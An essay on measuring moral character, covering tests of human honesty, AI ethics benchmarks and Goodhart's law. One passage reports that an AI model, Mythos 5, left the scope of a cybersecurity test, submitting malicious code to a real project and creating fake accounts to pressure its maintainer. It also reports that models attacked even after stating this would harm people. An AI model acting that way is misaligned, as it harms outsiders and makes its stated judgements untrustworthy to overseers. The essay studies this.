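Observing behaviour directly avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but the reason for an act may have nothing to do with character, as with Kant's shopkeeper. Social scientists often give people a bonus, let them donate it, and treat those who keep it as less generous. When Carlson and Crockett asked online workers why they had kept the money, 47 per cent gave financial need, such as unemployment or medical bills, as their main reason. The task therefore partly measures whether people can afford to donate. A long-established altruism scale has a similar flaw, since it asks whether respondents have helped to push a stranger's car out of the snow, which few people in warm climates have had the chance to do.

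The behaviours that are easiest to observe tend to reveal the least about character. A researcher can easily ask people to report a coin toss and pay them more for heads, but cheating an experimenter out of a dollar may have little to do with cheating a business partner. Giving a kidney to a stranger reveals much more, but almost nobody does it, so it can't distinguish between ordinary people. Serious wrongs are common enough to be informative, but people hide them. The Philosophers' Magazine's *How little we know about character* points out that there are many experiments on helping and few on stealing, because studies of actual theft are hard to set up.

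In one of the more ambitious methods, people wear a recorder that captures, for example, 30 seconds of sound every ten minutes for a week or two. Listeners then note when the wearer comforts, criticises or talks down to somebody. This records how people behave in everyday life, but it intrudes heavily on their privacy, and even teams of three or four listeners often agree only modestly about what they have heard. The method also suits compassion much better than honesty, because listeners can't tell from the sound of a sentence whether it is a lie.

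Even a well-designed field test can mean different things in different places. In a large international study, researchers handed in "lost" wallets and recorded whether anyone emailed the owner. A later study in China argued that in collectivist cultures, keeping the wallet safe until the owner comes back may be a better sign of integrity, though someone who did this without emailing would fail the original test.

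### Genes, brains and lie detectors

Biological measures are appealing because people can't easily fake them, but it is hard to infer character from them. This is clearest with genes, because someone who reforms completely after a terrible youth has the same genes as before.

The predictions are also weak. Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic differences, account for about 2 per cent of the variation in self-reported callousness and 11 per cent of the variation in self-reported empathy. They account for only about 22 per cent of the variation in height, which is more heritable and can be checked with a tape measure. The scores for callousness and empathy predict answers to questionnaires, so any flaws in self-report affect them too.

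Brain scans have shown larger differences between extreme groups. The size of the right amygdala, a region involved in responding to fear, differs by 0.93 standard deviations between people who have donated a kidney to a stranger and matched controls. That is a large effect in psychology, but the two groups overlap by about 65 per cent, so a scan could not reliably identify a donor. Lie detectors fail because they record signs of arousal, such as heart rate and sweating, which a nervous but honest person may show and a psychopath may not.

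### Ten thousand schoolchildren

The best-known attempt to measure honesty by conduct, and one of the oldest, is the Character Education Inquiry, which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May led at Columbia University in the 1920s. Its work on cheating and lying was reported in *Studies in deceit* (1928), by Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues. According to *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014), the researchers gave 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control to 10,865 children, most of them in the fifth to eighth grades, in 23 American communities. The tests covered the classroom, the home, play and athletics. The researchers also recorded the children's reputations among classmates and teachers, and checked whether a child who behaved well on one test behaved well on the others.

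The average correlation between any two tests was only about 0.20. If half the children cheated on each test, a child who cheated on one would have a 60 per cent chance of cheating on another, compared with 40 per cent for a child who didn't. Opportunity clearly mattered. Time's *Cheater Children* reported on May's tests of 245 pupils in Manhattan, 3 per cent of whom cheated even when teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters passed notes.

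Seventy years later, philosophers used the study as evidence in a dispute. Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued for *situationism*, the view that most people lack traits such as honesty and compassion, if having such a trait means showing it reliably in very different situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), Harman and Doris accepted "local" traits, which are stable but confined to one kind of situation. For example, a child might be reliably honest in spelling tests but reliably dishonest at games.

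They also relied on experiments in which trivial circumstances changed how people behaved. In one, students at a theological seminary came across a man slumped over and groaning. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare helped him, compared with 10 per cent of those who had just been told they were late. The analysis covered only 40 students, however, and people can seem more helpful outside experiments. Philpot and colleagues analysed 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them. On average, though, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened.

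Defenders of virtue ethics most often reply that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle both thought, so we should expect most people to lack it. That may save the moral theory, but it doesn't help anyone measure ordinary people's honesty. A better reply for that purpose is that a single test is a poor measure of almost anything. If one test correlates at *r* with another, a standard formula gives the correlation between the average of *k* such tests and the average of *k* others as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.20 and ten tests on each side, the result is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. The same data can therefore show that a child's average conduct over many occasions is fairly stable, even though one act of cheating is a weak predictor of the next.

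How useful this is depends on what one wants to predict. On the same assumptions, a child's average over ten tests correlates at only about 0.38 with the result of any one further test. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular nurse will own up after a particular error would still be mostly guessing after ten tests. The stable trait could also be a fear of getting caught rather than honesty.

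### Scoring the reasons people give

Hartshorne and May also tested what children knew about morality. One of the six articles in their collection *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* covers how individual children's standards relate to their behaviour. Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential moral psychologist of the next generation, focused on moral thinking.

In Kohlberg's interview, people hear a moral dilemma. The most famous is about Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that might save her. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal it, and why. The score depends only on the reasons. "No, he would go to prison" belongs to an early stage of moral development, and "no, society needs laws" belongs to a middle one. "Yes, a life matters more than property" can belong to a late stage if the person defends it as a general principle.

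Interviews are slow and scoring them takes training, so James Rest turned the method into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. It presents several dilemmas, each followed by a list of considerations, and people rank the four considerations they think matter most to the decision. Their first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The main score is the percentage of points that go to considerations from the highest stages. For example, if someone's first and third choices for a dilemma come from those stages, 6 of its 10 points count toward the score. Researchers still use a revised version, the DIT-2.

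Both instruments record how people reason, not what they do. Kohlberg thought this was enough, because "he who knows the good chooses the good". *Designing the Moral Dilemma Tests* (2023), a working paper from the University of Birmingham's Jubilee Centre, which studies character education, quotes this remark but reports that a 1980 review by Augusto Blasi found few correlations between people's stage of reasoning and their behaviour. Blasi's own summary was somewhat more favourable to Kohlberg. He found general support for a statistical link, though it varied greatly between kinds of behaviour. On either reading, a high score is weak evidence that a person will act well.

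The method also assumes that moral thinking is conscious. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* criticises Kohlberg for confining morality to explicit reasoning and so leaving out personality and unconscious influences. In an interview, Huckleberry Finn would probably have scored at a low stage, because he would have talked about stealing and what people would think of him.

A test of moral reasoning can also give a high score to someone who behaves badly, and this error matters more to a hospital. A surgeon may explain the principles of candour well and still not disclose a surgical mistake. Kotzee and Ignatowicz, in *Measuring Virtue in Medicine*, argue that the available tests for doctors have this limitation because they assess skill in reasoning about ethical principles, even though writers on medical ethics increasingly stress the doctor's character. The Defining Issues Test is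 still a sensible way to find out whether an ethics course has changed how students reason, which may be all the course promised.

### What a narrower scale can support

Measuring only compassion or only honesty avoids some of these problems. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and consequentialists generally think the lie is permissible or even required. But both agree that it is a lie, so a researcher can measure honesty without deciding whether the lie is wrong.

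Weighing is also easier when measuring one virtue, such as honesty, than when measuring overall goodness. Suppose overall goodness consists of four virtues with four facets each. An overall score has to balance the facets within each virtue and then the virtues against one another, while an honesty score only has to balance the facets of honesty. That is still difficult, because honesty includes telling the truth, not stealing, keeping reasonable promises, following fair rules and giving a complete account of the facts, and it's unclear how many broken promises equal one theft. Some people also mislead others by saying only true things, and common opinion may be too lenient about that.

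The methodological problems shrink less when the target is a single virtue. Self-ratings and ratings by friends are still too flattering. Sun and Schwitzgebel think that three tests of honesty support a conclusion about honesty better than three tests of different virtues support one about overall goodness, but they consider even the narrower inference highly problematic.

Lowering the stakes and not grading individuals helps more. In *Can virtue be measured?*, Curren and Kotzee (2014) consider three uses of measurement in schools: high-stakes testing, routine assessment of pupils and the evaluation of character education programmes. They think high-stakes testing would be ill-advised and counterproductive. But they argue that researchers could measure the growth of virtue across a population of students accurately enough to evaluate a programme, without working out how virtuous any one student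 is. Each student need only be assessed on a few aspects of virtue, as long as the assessments together cover every aspect.

The distinction between groups and individuals matters so much because a measure that is only modestly correlated with morality misjudges many individuals. Sun and Schwitzgebel expect any practical measure of overall morality to have at best a small to medium correlation with actual morality. Suppose an honesty scale has a correlation of 0.3 with honesty, which psychologists usually call medium, and an employer hires everyone in the top half of the scores. If scores and honesty both follow a bell curve, about 60 in every 100 people hired will be more honest than average, compared with 50 if the employer chose at random. About 40 in every 100 people turned away will also be more honest than average, and they will have lost a job because they were wrongly rated as dishonest.

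An employer might answer that interviewers already judge character, probably worse and with more prejudice, so even a small improvement is worth having. Sun and Schwitzgebel reply that people often hold their own impressions loosely, while a scientific-looking score invites confidence. Interviewers also make different mistakes, so a person misjudged by one may do better with the next, but if every employer uses the same test, it will put the same people at a disadvantage each time. The employer's argument would be stronger if the 60 in 100 held up among real applicants, but their inflated scores suggest that it wouldn't, even before they start to practise for the test.

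Measurement errors matter less when comparing group averages. If a school wants to know whether a course has made its pupils more compassionate, random errors largely cancel out over several hundred children. Exaggeration also cancels out if it is equally strong in the pupils who took the course and those who did not. But it can easily be stronger in those who took it, because a child who has spent a term reading about generous knights has learned which answer the teacher hopes for. The school should therefore also measure some of the children's behavior.

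Researchers can also claim to measure something narrower than character. *How to assess children's virtue literacy* describes the trial of a British programme that used classic stories to teach eight virtues to nine- to eleven-year-olds. The trial assessed "virtue literacy", roughly the children's grasp of what the virtues are and how they apply, which is much easier to test than whether the children have become braver or kinder.

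A rise in the average score may not show that a programme is good, either. *Assessing virtue* warns that an evaluation based only on quantities may favour programmes that indoctrinate, whereas character education is supposed to produce people who choose to act well. A school could presumably drill children into returning lost property without letting them ask why they should. Evaluators could detect this by looking at how the lessons work, but not from the scores alone.

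There is still no agreed instrument for measuring moral character. An article in The Hedgehog Review examined nearly 40 papers from a 2014 Oxford conference on whether virtue can be measured. Many confidently answered "yes", but virtually no two used the same method. The article concludes that "only a very good measure is better than none". That standard is too strict for research, where a noisy scale can show that two groups differ, or that people who think of themselves as compassionate are happier, but it seems about right for hiring, parole and school reports. A hospital could reasonably give its staff an honesty questionnaire before and after a course on candour, include a comparison group that hasn't taken the course, and publish the averages, but it has no good reason to record anybody's name.

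## Testing the moral judgement of AI systems

An AI system seems easier to test than a nurse because it can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon and has no job to lose if its answers look bad. Suppose a company offers the hospital a chatbot that advises staff on what to tell patients after an error, and advertises that it scored 92 per cent on an ethics benchmark. A *benchmark* is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers, which AI developers use to compare systems on tasks such as translation and mathematics. The managers need to know what the 92 per cent is evidence of.

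### Whether an ethics test can have an answer key

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can show how ethical a system is. A face recognition benchmark works because there is a fact about whose face is in each photograph, and the score is how often the system identifies the person correctly. An ethics benchmark would need correct answers of the same kind, but researchers can collect only people's moral judgements.

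The main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for example, passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. Someone could score a car's software by how closely its choices match the players' average choices. But even if most players would spare the young, it doesn't follow that a car should. The score would measure agreement with whoever played the game, which is at best a proxy for choosing rightly.

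Dilemmas are also poorly suited to tests with an answer key. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you act. In one version you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other you can stop it by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push anyone. Some utilitarians would do both, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push. Philosophers use the pair to bring out this disagreement, so marking one answer as correct defeats the purpose.

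Treating an answer key as the truth about ethics also assumes moral realism, and LaCroix and Luccioni object to taking that for granted. They add that benchmarks would fail even if moral facts did exist, because a deployed system will sooner or later face situations the test didn't include. A mistake in such a situation can hurt someone if the system drives a car or allocates treatment, whereas a chess program would only lose a game.

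These arguments don't show that a benchmark is impossible. If moral realism is contested, nobody can simply assume that an answer key is right, but some answers are much easier to defend than others. Few people would dispute that a surgeon shouldn't lie to a patient to hide a mistake. Unfamiliar situations limit how far the results of any test generalise, including those of a driving test. If the chatbot gives good advice in all of 200 cases drawn at random from the hospital's records, the managers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such cases. With 10,000 consultations a year, that could still mean up to 150 bad answers, and the calculation doesn't cover kinds of case that have never come up before.

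The managers may also care about agreement with a stated standard for its own sake. A chatbot that tells staff not to apologise gives advice that breaches the duty of candour, whatever the truth about metaethics. Similarly, LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about *values* instead of ethics, because values are plainly relative and anyone who claims to measure them has to state which values and whose. The company could still advertise its 92 per cent, but as agreement with, for example, the verdicts of 300 online workers, which would sound less impressive but let the managers know what they were buying.

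The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is an early test with an answer key. It scores a model on how often its classifications of short scenarios match the labels that the dataset treats as correct. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticised tests of this general kind in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They found that existing tests relied too much on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, focused on predicting verdicts at the expense of reasoning, and did not properly check whether a model recognises that it needs more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise object that evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements. For example, a nurse who asks a model whether to tell a patient about an error may not mention that the patient is sedated, or that the surgeon has already spoken to the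 family. A good adviser would ask about such details, but a test that accepts only "right" or "wrong" gives no credit for asking.

### Performance and competence

In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, distinguished two things a good score might show: *moral performance*, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, and *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper performs well, but his prices alone can't show whether he is morally competent. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author interviewed by UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, thinks that talk of AI's "moral expertise" presumes a capacity nobody has yet tested for.

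According to the paper, the distinction matters even to a hospital that only wants good advice, because competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale. A model that recommends honesty because the patient has a right to know should still do so when the details change, but one that has picked up on the phrase "duty of candour" may not.

Testing for competence is difficult partly because models can imitate moral reasoning. Their training data contains the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a thoughtful answer may be little more than recall. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend new cases designed to catch imitation, such as one involving artificial insemination and very complicated family relationships. They also recommend repeating each case in different words and formats. In one study they cite, models gave different and sometimes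 opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short open-ended answers.

Another difficulty is that many considerations interact. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding plans for a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A test could vary such details one at a time and check that the model's answer changes only when a morally relevant detail does.

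The last difficulty is that moral standards differ between cultures and professions, so an answer that is competent in one may be unacceptable in another. Haas and colleagues suggest that it may take a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures, and they don't think a clever test can solve the problem.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) partly avoids the disagreement over standards by testing whether a model's choices are coherent, without deciding which choices are right. In one of its three scenarios, an AI agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals escape. The study used five paraphrases of the scenario at each of five levels of harm, from a contained leak to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school, and ran each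 version 100 times. Paraphrasing shouldn't change the agent's choice, and more harm may change it in only one direction. An agent that intervenes in moderate leaks but waits in small and large ones is therefore incoherent.

None of the nine models tested was coherent across all three scenarios. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action in question by 99 percentage points. Someone who tested that model with only one wording would have found it almost perfectly consistent but misjudged what it did under another. A coherent model can still be a bad one, since a chatbot that always advised staff to hide their errors would look very stable.

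### Scoring the reasons a model gives

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee et al., 2025) scores models on their reasoning instead of their verdicts. Some of its 1,000 cases are everyday questions, such as whether to force yourself to eat a friend's unappealing dinner. In others, an AI system must decide how to act, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each case, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote a *rubric*, a list of at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and another expert reviewed it. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total.

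Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second AI model judges whether the reasoning meets it. Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, while reasoning that meets every negative criterion and no positive one scores 0. If a rubric had weights of 3, 2, 1 and −2, reasoning that missed only the least important positive criterion would earn 7 of the 8 available points, for a score of 87.5.

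A rubric can give good marks to reasoning for either side of a dilemma. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good answers arguing for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so there was no sign that the rubrics favoured either. Scoring with rubrics avoids part of LaCroix and Luccioni's objection because it needs no key of correct verdicts, but the rubrics still record what some philosophers think good reasoning contains. Because the experts' own answers scored well below the maximum, a model with a middling score may reason as well as they do.

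The models met about four in five of the criteria for avoiding harm, but fewer than half of those for logically weighing considerations against each other. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics or coding. Chiu and colleagues concluded that frontier models were lacking in moral reasoning.

The scores Chiu and colleagues reported may partly reflect the length of the models' reasoning. In several families of models, a smaller model outscored the largest one, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so have more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers therefore also reported a score corrected for length, with 1,000 characters as the standard, so a score of 80 for 2,000 characters of reasoning would become 40. This correction put the largest model first in four of the five families. Neither score is clearly the right one, since thoroughness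 and brevity are both good qualities in an adviser. The AI judge also makes mistakes. Its agreement with human graders was about 76 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the best judge the researchers tried, which cost 80 times as much, did only slightly better.

### The same models with a different task

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had to list everything that matters in a case, while the models had to give an answer, and a good answer doesn't mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics too. For 100 of the cases, they used the benchmark's AI judge to measure how much of the human rubric appeared in each model's rubric.

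| Model | Human rubric captured by the model's rubric (%) | Score for the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The top three frontier models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the human content when they wrote rubrics, but scored only 68 to 72 in open answers. So a model may be able to identify a consideration that it leaves out of its answer. The open-answer score is therefore too low as a measure of which considerations a model can recognise, but it may be about right as a measure of what a model will mention when nobody asks for a list. The second measure matters more to the hospital, because a nurse with a question will read the chatbot's answer and never see its rubric.

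The results from the four small models weaken the case for the new measure. LLaMA 3.1 8B, for example, captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Small models may be that good at spotting what matters, as Zhu and Lazar believe. But a long list of familiar considerations would also capture much of the rubrics, because this comparison doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. Either way, the rubric task hardly distinguishes between models whose scores on open answers differ by up to 18 points.

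Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the human rubrics. The benchmark's instructions require each criterion to describe something that most good responses would include, without tying it to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrote those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process altered 5,043 criteria, or 44 per cent. Many of the originals combined several demands, requiring a response to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the conclusion. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

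The rise is partly to be expected, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. It doesn't show that 89 is the true figure and 71 was a mistake. AI models decided which criteria broke the rule, and a philosopher might object that some of the lost detail was the part worth testing. Zhu and Lazar themselves point out that, without human answers to the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a person's.

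The score itself is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reasons, since it moved by 18 points while the models' answers stayed the same. The models' ranking is somewhat more stable. The top three and bottom three models were the same before and after the rewriting, but the middle changed a good deal. GPT-5.4 rose from ninth place to fifth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from sixth to tenth. If the chatbot's 92 per cent came from a test like this, the managers could reasonably use the test to avoid a system near the bottom of the table, but not to choose between two in the middle.

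### Whether a model has a ranking at all

Even a fair rubric would not show whether a model weighs moral considerations or only mentions them. Wasson and colleagues tested whether models' choices between wrongs fit some ranking, which is one minimal condition for weighing. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which wrong was worse. Each wrong breached one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

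Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single noisy ranking. Only 8 fitted a firm ranking, which at most one answer in ten may contradict, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of several rankings fitted 13. Wasson and colleagues note that transitivity held in the human study whose design they followed. Still, random answers about seven wrongs would rarely be transitive, so 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce.

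The effect of presentation order is more worrying. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other. People's moral judgements also show order effects, but a hospital would not want advice on candour to depend on which option a nurse typed first.

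Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them. For three of the models, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. The table below shows how this can happen, using a small example. It gives the probability that a model picks the first wrong in each pair as the worse one.

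| | Lying over theft | Theft over betrayal | Lying over betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the first set, the model usually picks lying over theft, theft over betrayal and betrayal over lying, so its preferences form a circle. In the second set, the circle runs in the opposite direction. Yet the averages rank lying first, theft second and betrayal last, an order found in neither set. A benchmark that publishes only an average over many prompts could likewise report stable moral priorities that the model doesn't have.

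All five models ran without reasoning, because the method reads the probabilities for the first word of the answer. The results are therefore evidence about snap judgements. Models that reason first can reach different conclusions and might be more consistent, but Wasson and colleagues leave that question open.

### What a model says and what it does

The tests above examine what a model writes or chooses in response to a described case. An AI agent also acts, and its actions can differ from its answers. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that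 no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the moment before the attack and added evidence to the model's notes on its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when they asked it separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with sixteen additions. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked despite stating that this would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models.

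Those answers would have passed a question-based ethics test. Kohlberg's interviews had a similar weakness with people, but an AI agent is easier to observe at work, because researchers can put it through the same simulated situation hundreds of times without hurting anybody. If the hospital lets its chatbot send letters to patients, the managers should first give it invented incidents to handle from start to finish, including some where the truth is embarrassing, and read what it sends.

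## Rewarding the measure: how the proxy and the good separate

Suppose the hospital's board pays a bonus to any ward manager whose ward sends at least 90 per cent of its letters within ten days of a serious error. The bonus turns the letter count from a proxy for honesty into a target. In the 1970s an economist and a psychologist, working on different problems, each described what tends to happen next.

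### The laws of Goodhart and Campbell

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Economists can define that amount in several ways, and each country tended to choose the definition whose relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that these failures fitted "Goodhart's law", that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

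In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed some of the relationships anyway. Choosing the definition with the best record is also likely to lead to disappointment, because part of a very good record is usually luck. But luck alone should have left the chosen definitions no worse than the others. Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the definitions that central banks had made into targets.

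Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the policy that governs them changes. He considers his law rather more general because it also covers the authorities, who want to show that they met their targets and so may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. For example, a hospital board that has publicly promised 90 per cent has little reason to investigate a ward that reports 91.

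Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is the share of crimes that the police solve. Under pressure to raise this share, some officers did not record a complaint until they had solved the case, which made the statistic unreliable. Some burglars also got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed, which corrupted justice itself. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

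Campbell probably described the problem first. He presented a version of the paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's remark, and had already observed in *Reforms as experiments* (1969) that most administrators prefer evaluations whose results they can control. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) credits both men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is stronger than Goodhart's version, which describes only a tendency. The hospital's letter count could still be a fair guide to honesty after the bonus, though a worse one than before.

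Neither law explains why the proxy and the goal separate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together. Only the adversarial mechanism involves people whose aims differ from the board's.

### Giving an award to the top ward

The regressional effect appears even if nobody reacts to the target. Suppose the board uses last year's figures to give an award to the ward with the highest score. That ward is probably both more honest than most and luckier, perhaps because it had an efficient clerk or no postal strikes. By choosing the highest score, the board selects for both honesty and luck.

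For the sake of the arithmetic, assume that degrees of honesty can carry numbers, and that each ward's score is its honesty plus an error. Both follow a bell curve, both average zero across the wards, and the size of the error has nothing to do with the ward's honesty. The expected honesty of a ward with score *p* is then

*p* × var(honesty) / (var(honesty) + var(error)),

where var stands for the variance, a measure of how widely something is spread. If honesty and error have equal variances, a ward that scores 2 has an expected honesty of 1. This makes sense because honesty and luck are equally good explanations of a high score, so on average each accounts for half of it. If the error has four times the variance of honesty, luck accounts for four fifths, and the ward's expected honesty is only 0.4.

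How far the winning ward falls short of the most honest one depends on the size of the error. If there are 100 wards, and honesty and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the most honest ward will on average be about 2.5 above the mean in honesty, and the ward with the highest score only about 1.8 above it. That is still a very honest ward, so the regressional effect alone is no reason to abandon the award. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable, since no proxy is exact.

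*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a team that picks basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest of the four to overcome. The board can use the formula to discount each score. This can change the ranking, because a small ward with few serious errors has a noisier score than a large one. Suppose a small ward scores 2 and its error variance is four times the variance of honesty, while a large ward scores 1 and its two variances are equal. The small ward's expected honesty is 0.4 and the large ward's is 0.5, so the large ward should get the award.

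These results depend on the bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, they are rare but not negligible. Suppose the letter count is exactly right in 99 wards out of 100, but in the other a software fault adds 10 to the score. Honesty still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A ward that scores 2.5 is almost certainly as honest as its score suggests. A ward that scores 10 almost certainly has the fault, because honesty of 10 practically never occurs. Its expected honesty is therefore about 0, the same as a typical ward's, and the board would do much better to choose the ward that scores 2.5.

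In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the general case and find that normally distributed errors produce only a weak version of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law (roughly, doubling the size of an error always makes it rarer by the same factor) and have a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Choosing a higher score there tends to mean getting less of what one wanted. A board that rewards only the best scores should therefore care more about whether a few of its counting errors are enormous than about their average size.

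### Letters on day one

The extremal effect occurs when pressure on the score moves it into a range where its relationship to the goal is different. Suppose the hospital reviews its past letters, all sent between day 6 and day 20, and finds that patients understood more when the letter came sooner. The board might conclude that sooner is always better and reward letters sent on day 1. But on day 1 nobody yet knows how the surgeon came to damage the patient's bowel, so staff can write only that something went wrong and that they are sorry.

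According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen in two ways. The board may have used too simple a model, for example by fitting a straight line to a relationship that curves outside the range the board observed. Or the relationship may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can handle and the readings come out too low. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change can be sharp. Discounting the scores doesn't help, because the discount is based on past letters, none of which went out on day 1.

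### Software, diligent managers and changed dates

In the causal effect, the board's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, when the software posts a template letter on day nine, wards whose staff would rather have said nothing score as well as honest ones.

The letter count can also become a poor guide to the conversations when the intervention does some good. If a diligent ward manager makes both prompt letters and full conversations more likely, the board can improve both by giving every ward a diligent manager. Once all the managers are equally diligent, the remaining differences in the letter count come from other things, such as the post, and have little to do with the conversations. The crudest intervention is to change the number itself, for example by altering the dates on the letters, which would raise the board's score without helping patients.

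The proxy and the good also separate when people mistake a correlation for a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but if developers select for length, they get longer answers that are no better. If the hospital's most candid letters happen to be long, paying staff by the page will produce long letters, but not necessarily candid ones.

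### What staff can do about a bonus

The adversarial effect comes from people who have their own reasons to care about the score. The hospital recorded 120 serious errors and sent letters on time for 90 of them, or 75 per cent. If staff reclassify 20 of the 30 late cases as minor errors, the figure becomes 90 out of 100, and the managers get their bonus without anyone writing another letter. Staff could also record 180 trivial slips as serious errors and promptly send a template letter for each, which would make the figure 270 out of 300, also 90 per cent.

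The second trick resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect it. The story may not be true, but rewarding people for dealing with a problem can give them a reason to create more of it.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes subtler responses that were common among Soviet managers, whose factories had state production targets. *Threshold effects* arise because only one point on the scale matters. Once a letter has missed day ten, staff have no financial reason to send it on day 11 instead of day 40, so the patients who have already waited longest may wait longer still. Staff on a ward at 98 per cent can also relax until the figure falls to 90.

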